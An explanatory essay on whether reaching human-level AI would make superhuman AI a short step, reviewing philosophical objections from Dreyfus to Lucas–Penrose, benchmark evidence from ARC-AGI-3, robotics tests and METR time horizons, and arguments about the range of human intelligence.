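In a new edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that networks could learn without rules but doubted that they would generalise as people do. Many different patterns fit any set of examples, and a network without human needs or a human body may learn one that no person would consider. The Dreyfus brothers told a story about an army network that had supposedly learned to spot tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but in *The Yale Review* Mitchell describes a documented case. A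 network that classified skin lesions very accurately was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

This part of Dreyfus's argument predicts measurable failures, and its predictions have been fairly accurate. Models that advise walking to the car wash have also learned a pattern that fits most examples, but they miss that the car has to get there. It's less clear that only a body could correct such errors. The network trained on random taxi journeys handled detours much better than the one trained on efficient routes, though both learned only from text. If more varied examples can correct most of the errors that a body would, Dreyfus's objection gives little reason to think the jump to superhuman intelligence is larger.

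### Judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, was appalled when some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI, once asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was badly wrong, because a judge's understanding of other people comes partly from having lived as one of them, and some of it can't be put into words. He also argued that we ought not to let computers make some decisions, even if they can.

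That last claim is moral, and it would stand even if a program matched the best judges in every case, so it has no bearing on the size of the jump. Weizenbaum's claim about knowledge might affect it. That claim applies to networks as much as to rule-based programs, since neither has had a human childhood, but a language model has learned from accounts by millions of people who have. If judges know something important that people never write down, a model should make worse decisions than judges in the cases that depend on it, and researchers could compare the two. If the model's decisions are equally good, only the moral part of Weizenbaum's objection remains.

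In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes "reckoning" from "judgment". Reckoning is the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and it includes what neural networks learn from data. Judgment is thought that is committed to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in it. Smith credits neural networks with coping with a world that does not come neatly divided into objects, where rule-based programs failed, but he still classes them as reckoning systems.

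In Smith's view, they don't grasp the difference between their representation of a thing and the thing itself. For example, a satnav might direct a driver onto a bridge that has been demolished. It has a map and an algorithm for finding routes, but no notion of a real road that the map could get wrong. The driver sees that the bridge is gone and stops. A system with judgement would treat the road as the test of whether its map was right, and would care enough about the road to give up the map. Smith quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

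Some of the errors that Wu and colleagues collected fit this description. GLM-5.1 often recognised that a plan was impossible and carried on with it, rather like a driver who sees that the bridge is gone and follows the satnav anyway. Smith's account predicts more failures of this kind, especially where nobody asks the system to check. But suppose that later models reliably notice such problems and stop. Smith could still maintain that they had only learned to reckon their way to the right behaviour. His theory would then no longer predict any difference that a test could find, and it would give no reason to think that the jump to human-level performance was large. (He doesn't claim that no machine could ever have judgement, only that present methods don't provide it.)

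### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle presented his best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It runs:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English, which tells him how to respond to Chinese symbols by their shapes alone.
2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rulebook and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's.
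3. He doesn't understand a word of either.
4. A computer running a program does nothing that he doesn't do.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, much as a nerve cell is one part of a brain, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say he would then be running a second mind, whose understanding he wouldn't share. Each side finds the other's description of this case absurd, and nobody has found a way to settle the dispute.

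The argument covers neural networks too, because a person could do their arithmetic by hand. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or about $8 \times 10^{11}$ steps. At one step per second, a single token would take more than 25,000 years, so it's hard to trust our intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990 by imagining a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. A moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because he can't wave the magnet nearly fast enough, but he would be wrong to conclude that light must be something other than electromagnetic waves.

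Searle also observed that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and thought that simulated understanding would likewise not be real understanding. But a simulated sum gives a real answer. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like a storm or more like addition.

Searle accepts that the program could behave capably but denies that it understands. The second step of his argument assumes answers as good as a native speaker's, so a machine's performance can't count for or against him. He also accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as biological machines. If human-level intelligence means performing as well as a competent person, his argument doesn't affect the size of the jump. It does matter if the definition includes understanding, but then we need some way other than performance to find out whether a machine understands.

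### What Gödel's theorem implies about machines

The Lucas–Penrose argument, by contrast, is about something that machines supposedly cannot do. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. For any such system $F$ that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that is true exactly when $F$ cannot prove it:

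$$G_F \;\leftrightarrow\; \neg\,\text{Provable}_F(G_F)$$

If $F$ is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then $F$ can't prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true.

The philosopher John Lucas used this result against machine minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

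1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. The statements it can prove make up a formal system $F$.
3. If $F$ is consistent, the machine can't prove $G_F$.
4. The mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding depends on some physical process in the brain that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity. If he were right, the jump would be impossible for any ordinary computer, however large. He also applied the argument to machines that learn, because a learning procedure is itself a computation.

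The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, targets the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true. $F$ can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent, and $F$ is supposed to be as complicated as everything a mathematician can do. People have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege, one of the best logicians of the age, had based arithmetic.

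The argument also assumes that the machine never contradicts itself, but the theorem sets no such limit on a system that sometimes does. Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. Language models and mathematicians both make mistakes and correct some of them.

Even if the Lucas–Penrose argument worked, it would have very few measurable consequences. It identifies only one kind of statement that a machine could not prove, and for a real language model such a statement would be far too long for a person to read. Most of the mathematics that people do can be written as formal proofs, and Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems are proofs of this kind. A machine could therefore have this limit and still outdo every mathematician at the problems they work on.

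### Bodies, drives and caring

Mitchell gives bodies, drives and caring about consequences a more practical role. She writes in The Yale Review that most AI researchers have treated them as irrelevant to intelligence, and that the success of language models has encouraged the belief that intelligence can be separated from "the messy world of bodies, emotions, and caring". She grants that language captures an enormous amount about the world, but thinks the models' strange errors show that any internal picture they have of it is unlike ours.

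Jaeger (2023) argues that living things constantly make and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas someone else sets an algorithm's goals. Pothos and Widdows compare people with other animals and conclude that achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories require language, invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. They think chatbots are currently limited by their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

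Chen and colleagues answer that general intelligence does not require these features of human minds. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they write that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio and to a brain kept alive in a vat. According to Johnson, they also mention that an octopus can control its eight arms independently. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't do this.

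In an objection at Daily Nous, Will Conner takes the case for embodiment to be that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which doesn't require a human body. He adds that Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues cite, was an embodied person with purposes of his own. Hawking also had full use of his body into early adulthood. His case shows that a mature mind can do superb work with very little movement, but not that such a mind could have developed without a body. Similarly, the patients who reason without language don't show that a child could learn to reason without it.

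The claim that intelligence requires a body can be about what the word means or about what causes intelligence. If having a body is part of the definition, then no disembodied system is intelligent, even one that does every desk job well, and no test could show otherwise. If a body is needed to acquire certain abilities, then systems without one should be bad at those things, which can be tested. Mitchell cites the models' errors as evidence, which only makes sense if the claim is about causes.

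The errors are suggestive but not strong evidence for this view, since many of them, such as miscounted letters and invented birthdays, have other explanations. A better test would be to train two models on the same text, let one also act in a physical or simulated world, and then give both new questions of the car-wash type. If the second model did much better, and extra text didn't help the first catch up, that would be good evidence that acting in the world supplies something that reading doesn't.

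Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. This lack of independent goals may matter more for learning than for carrying out a task. An agent can break an assigned task into smaller goals without any desires of its own. But a curious child chooses experiences that teach it something, while a model in training gets whatever its developers provide. If curiosity is important, models should learn unfamiliar things more slowly than people do, which researchers can measure.

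Someone who cares about consequences should check for problems without being asked. A good nurse will query a prescription that looks wrong, even if she was only told to give the patient the medicine. Developers can reward a model for querying prescriptions, but they can't list every consequence a decent person would worry about. If training can't replace caring, models should be careful where developers have rewarded care and careless elsewhere, and this gap should persist as training broadens. If the gap disappears, patients will be as safe with the model as with a nurse who cares, though people may still disagree about whether the model cares.

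## How well do language models learn, perceive and act in unfamiliar settings?

People write a lot about what they know, but much less about how they see, move or remember last week's work. If text leaves out a large part of intelligence, language models should do worst at these things and at handling situations nobody has described to them. Researchers have measured all of these abilities, and some of the scores rose very quickly in 2026.

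### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, whose 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks and Gary Marcus, scores AI systems against the standard of a well-educated adult. The authors started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10% and divided that among narrower tasks. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn 2% for deduction, 4% for induction, 2% for understanding other minds, 1% for planning and 1% for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which the authors count as AGI.

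| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
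| Total | 27% | 57% |

Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning accounted for 17 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Another 12 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process. But GPT-5 still scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes identifying the flat shape that can't fold into a cube.

Both models scored zero for storing memories. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues discussed earlier in the week. The models fail because a network's weights change during training but not during use. Whatever a model picks up during a conversation exists only in its context and disappears when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it.

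A high total can hide a severe weakness. A system that was perfect at nine abilities but could store no memories would score 90%, yet a person with that profile would have severe amnesia and couldn't hold most jobs. The total also doesn't indicate how long the other 43 points will take, because the abilities are weighted equally to reward breadth, regardless of how hard each one is to build.

The score also leaves out touch and motor skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) notes that Hendrycks and his co-authors excluded six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' list of 16 broad abilities. The paper still relies on the original scores, and no full rescoring of newer models seems to have appeared, so some of GPT-5's zeros may be out of date.

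### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its intelligence is the average, over many tasks it has learned to do, of

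$$\frac{\text{how far the task differs from what the system has met before}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience of the task}}.$$

If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. Chen and colleagues took the opposite view, saying that a slow learner of chess can become as good a player as a fast one.

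Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to test this kind of learning. It consists of the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used to study errors. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of passive intelligence, since the solver receives all the examples at the start. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games.

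The best model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The average reduction was 51.7% per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the pieces and plan its moves.

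Those written rules are a world model in the relevant sense, because Astra used them to predict what its actions would do in a game it had not seen. A system that could only repeat associations from its training text could not have got this far. This is a real change from the taxi and orbit networks, which predicted well without learning the underlying rules, although those networks were far smaller and could not experiment.

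It is less clear that Astra learns as efficiently as a person. The comparison of actions covers only the experience gained inside each game, while Chollet's formula also includes what the player knew beforehand. Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and its developers could have given it practice on similar games once the test was public. People also bring years of experience, often including video games, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. According to Live Science, ARC Prize itself says that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

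### How the same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model the current screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on the day of its release. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it became too long.

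| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | about $48,000 | 98.4% | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | about $41,000 | 99.9% | about $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 | 98.6% | about $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, reducing Astra's reasoning effort made its score much worse and raised the cost, because it made more moves. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra could evidently work out the games at every setting in the table, but had trouble continuing from its own notes.

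OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored three times as high when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.

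Critics quoted by Live Science object that the second harness is proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. That is a good reason to use 62.7% when comparing Astra with other companies' models. For a comparison with people, the higher figure seems fairer, because human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The 37-point difference came from software around the network, so anyone who took the lower score as a measure of Astra's reasoning would have badly underestimated it.

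But the preserved reasoning lasts only until the game ends. A person would probably be better at these games after playing fifty of them, but Astra's weights would be unchanged.

### Seeing and moving

Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several language models could control a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, on tasks such as moving a plate onto the stove. Each model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, and responded with the gripper's next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several models completed none. Newer models were more likely than older ones to reach the right object and grasp it, but they usually failed before completing the task.

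Two-legged robots were even harder. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their commands. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but current models can issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

Some of this difficulty comes from the controls. A person who had to set the force in each of a humanoid's joints by typing numbers would presumably fail too, since people don't consciously control their own muscles that way. The kitchen arm is a better test of the models, because moving its hand is a bit like using a joystick, which most adults could probably learn to do in an afternoon.

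The models did better when another network controlled the details of movement. In eleven navigation tasks, Berman and colleagues had the models steer a four-legged robot that could already walk. In nearly all of them, the model had to navigate using images from a forward-facing camera. The tasks included searching an arena for a hidden red ball and returning to the starting point after the coloured markers along the route had disappeared. The best model averaged 54 out of 100.

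Because the models didn't have to control the robot's walking, most of the lost points reflect problems with vision and spatial awareness. The models did badly when they had to remember a layout, keep track of the robot's position or plan a long series of moves without checking the result. Progress between versions was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at noticing from a picture that a turn was incomplete, but when invisible walls blocked the direct route, it scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

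Later results are better, though they come from different tests. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor scored 27.6% and Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which adds that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems designed to control robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a real factory, but sorting the same kinds of part is a narrow job, and the system still fails on 40 of every 1,000 parts.

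The definition of human-level intelligence used so far covers mental tasks, not physical skill, so a model that can't lift a plate could still be an excellent lawyer. But the navigation failures are partly failures of memory and planning, which legal work requires.

### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun has argued that language models will always be unreliable at long tasks because each token depends on the ones before it, so errors compound. Suppose that every step has the same chance $e$ of a fatal mistake, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then

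$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n.$$

The table shows what happens when the chance of a mistake is 1% per step, and when the model finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes.

| Number of steps | No repairs | Nine in ten mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that mistakes ruin the answer. A clumsy word seldom does, and a model can go back and correct a wrong step in a calculation. Astra's work on Erdős's problems suggests that models can be very effective at correcting their mistakes. Suppose one of its proofs required 100,000 tokens of reasoning. To succeed even half the time, a model could make ruinous mistakes that it never corrected in no more than about 0.0007% of those tokens. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt. It used the Lean software to check for invalid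 steps, which would have made its mistakes much easier to find.

LeCun's formula is therefore more useful for explaining what determines reliability than for proving that models must fail. It implies that halving the rate of unrepaired errors doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time, so gains that look small on a short test can make a big difference to a long job. But if a model can't reliably tell that something has gone wrong, as with a misjudged research direction, it can't repair many of its errors and still won't be able to complete long jobs.

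### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

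Time horizons have grown faster than some researchers who study them expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

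The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those the researchers estimated the human time instead of measuring it. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these 14 tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which developers already train their models to do.

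The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through this 2-to-30-minute range accounts for part of the early growth in time horizons, but none of the later growth.

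A 50% horizon also sounds more useful than it is. If errors strike at a constant rate, the length of task that a model completes with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = t_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then be 80% reliable on tasks of about four hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Employers expect a person to complete a day's work successfully much more than half the time.

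We can check this assumption on real work using OpenAI's own records. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the error rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the October rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21%, well below the actual 35%.

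The agents may have been repairing their mistakes, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would also produce this pattern. If agents succeeded 90% of the time on half of the shorter tasks and 2% of the time on the other half, they would average 46%. Squaring each rate gives 81% and nearly zero, for an average of about 41%. OpenAI does report large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

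These figures put the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's research at roughly three hours or less in October, well below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites this kind of gap as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than real work. The essay also argues that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. Agents do seem to perform worse on real work than on the benchmark, but they are improving quickly there too. In OpenAI's figures, success at the shorter tasks doubled in seven months and success at the longer ones nearly tripled.

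METR has since tried to make its tasks less tidy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did less well on work that depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

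Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models office tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore lead an index built from benchmarks and still perform below the level of a competent worker in a research office.

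### Is something missing?

Ilya Sutskever has said that models generalise much worse than people, and he illustrated this with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and then has the better career. Sutskever compares today's models to the first student, because developers train them intensively on the kinds of problem that appear in tests. If he is right, more training of that sort will improve the models' test scores more than their usefulness, which fits what Hong found. Sutskever thinks researchers still have to discover why people learn so much from so little.

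Other critics emphasise learning on the job. A new accountant makes fewer mistakes in her sixth month than in her first because she has learned which clients pay late and how her manager likes the figures set out. An agent can keep notes and read them before each task, but its weights don't change. Developers could update the weights after each day's work, but training a network on a small amount of new material can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each customer would also need a separate copy of the model.

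LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that learn mainly from video. By the age of four, he calculates, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around two million bytes a second through the eyes:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

The 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training run come to about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, or a fifth as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap between text and vision, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. Children who are blind from birth also grow up intelligent, so a large quantity of visual data can't be essential.

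In LeCun's design, a network watches video and learns to predict what will happen next, in terms of a compact description of the scene. It doesn't try to predict every pixel, since details such as the movement of leaves are impossible to predict and rarely matter. To act, the system compares possible sequences of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and chooses the one that minimises

$$D\big(\hat{s}(a_1, \dots, a_k),\ g\big),$$

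where $\hat{s}$ is the predicted state of the world after those actions, $g$ is the goal and $D$ measures how far apart they are. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. When the researchers gave it a picture of the desired result, it could make a robot arm pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had never trained.

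Planning this way lets a system reject a bad action before taking it. But LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies here too, since each predicted state depends on the one before. The system can limit these errors by observing the world after each action and planning again, much as a language model can by checking its work. V-JEPA 2's successes have been in short physical tasks, and nobody has yet shown that the method leads to the reasoning and broad knowledge that language models already have.

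People who think that more training and better tools will be enough can point to ARC-AGI-3. It was designed to expose what the models lacked, yet the best score with the same harness for everyone rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. The robot experiments offer less obvious support. In simple control tasks, older and newer Claude models mostly did about equally well on the first attempt, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. Training had apparently made the models better at learning from their mistakes, at least within one session. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

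This evidence is less general than it looks, because the fastest gains have come where software can check the result, as in games, programming and formal proofs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up, and METR's results on judgement suggest that they haven't. If scores on these harder-to-verify tasks start to rise as a side effect of training on checkable ones, the case for a missing ingredient will become much weaker. If they stay low while results on games and proofs keep improving, Sutskever's first student will look like an accurate description of the models.

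How well an agent's memory works may depend on what a job requires it to remember. Notes should work for a client's address or a manager's preferences, and Astra's results show how much a model gains when software preserves its reasoning. Notes will work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, like judging how firmly to grip a wet plate. Developers can train the next version of a model on records of such work. That takes months, whereas a person improves daily, but every copy of the model then gets the improvement at once.

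## Would human-level intelligence make superhuman intelligence a short step?

Reaching human-level intelligence would close only the first of the two gaps. The size of the second depends on how far the best people are ahead of ordinary ones and how much the new machines could help build their successors.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and most of the line to their right. People usually picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends, but he puts them almost touching because their brains have the same parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist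 Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Nick Bostrom used the same picture to predict how fast AI would improve. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, he expects AI to need years of hard work to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's, and more years to reach the village idiot's. He expects it to pass the cleverest physicists moments later, because he doesn't think progress will stop at the human level.

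Yudkowsky also thinks that even Einstein's brain was badly suited to physics. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over how to divide meat, and a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. Nobody comes close, so he thinks minds could be much more intelligent than ours.

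A machine would have other advantages even if it thought no better than a person. Educating a researcher takes more than twenty years, but the owner of a trained network can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as the available computers allow. A thousand copies thinking at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of one person's thinking in a year, if the work could be divided among them without loss. Developers can also change a network, test it and keep the change if it helps.

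We can't tell from the diagram how large the second gap is, because its scale has no agreed unit. Einstein and the village idiot are close in brain design but far apart in their ability in physics. Bostrom's conclusion depends on a third measure, how long developers take to get from one level to the other, which we can check for tasks on which machines have already reached both levels.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

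AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, thinks human intelligence varies widely. *The range of human intelligence*, on the group's site, cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam, a US university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

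The group also dated machines' progress through the range of human performance. The table combines *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) with companion pages, including Grace's on Go (2020), Korzekwa's on the strategy video game StarCraft (2020), and the group's on English draughts, the ImageNet photo collection (2020) and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images.

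| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best person, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best person, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | beginner, by 1961 | above the best person, 1994 | more than 33 years |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | above the best person, 2018 | about 21 years |
| Classifying photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
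| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below an expert | expert | about 10 years |

The last two rows cover only part of the human range, but classifying photographs looks more like what Bostrom described. Programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then three more years to match a trained one.

Chess programs seem to have improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the best human player. The best program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in 2020, a gain of about 43 points a year through the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. The comparison is inexact because the early ratings are rough and programs are now rated mostly on games against one another. As Bostrom predicted for AI in general, progress did not stop at human level, but chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range.

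Language models have crossed some ranges of ability much faster. In 2023, GPT-4 lacked more than half of the mathematical skills that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect of a well-educated adult, and by 2026 Astra was proving open conjectures. For decades, a few programmers with slow computers did most of the work on chess and Go, so the pace of progress in those games is a poor guide to a field with today's budgets.

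AI Impacts itself warns against inferring much about AI from differences between people. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and they act like broken parts in a machine. A hundred nearly identical machines with different broken parts would vary widely in output, but an engineer couldn't learn from this variation how hard it is to improve a working machine. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds this explanation incomplete, because the distance from a mouse to an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the distance from an average person to Einstein.

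In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett suggests that the two sides are measuring different things, one competence and the other the ability to learn. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is vastly better at chess than Barnett, but he has also practised for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett thinks most people with equal background and effort would learn a new task at similar rates. (He accepts that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try, and attributes this to the equivalent of a broken part.) Yudkowsky could therefore be right about learning and AI Impacts right about competence.

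This distinction affects how much we can infer from the table. AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000, so it learned far less efficiently than he did. If a machine could learn as well as an ordinary person, it might match specialists in one field after another by practising. It could do so very quickly in fields where practice needs only a computer. The second gap might then be short, even though chess took 49 years. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people suggests they have not yet reached this stage.

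### When would a jagged system reach human level?

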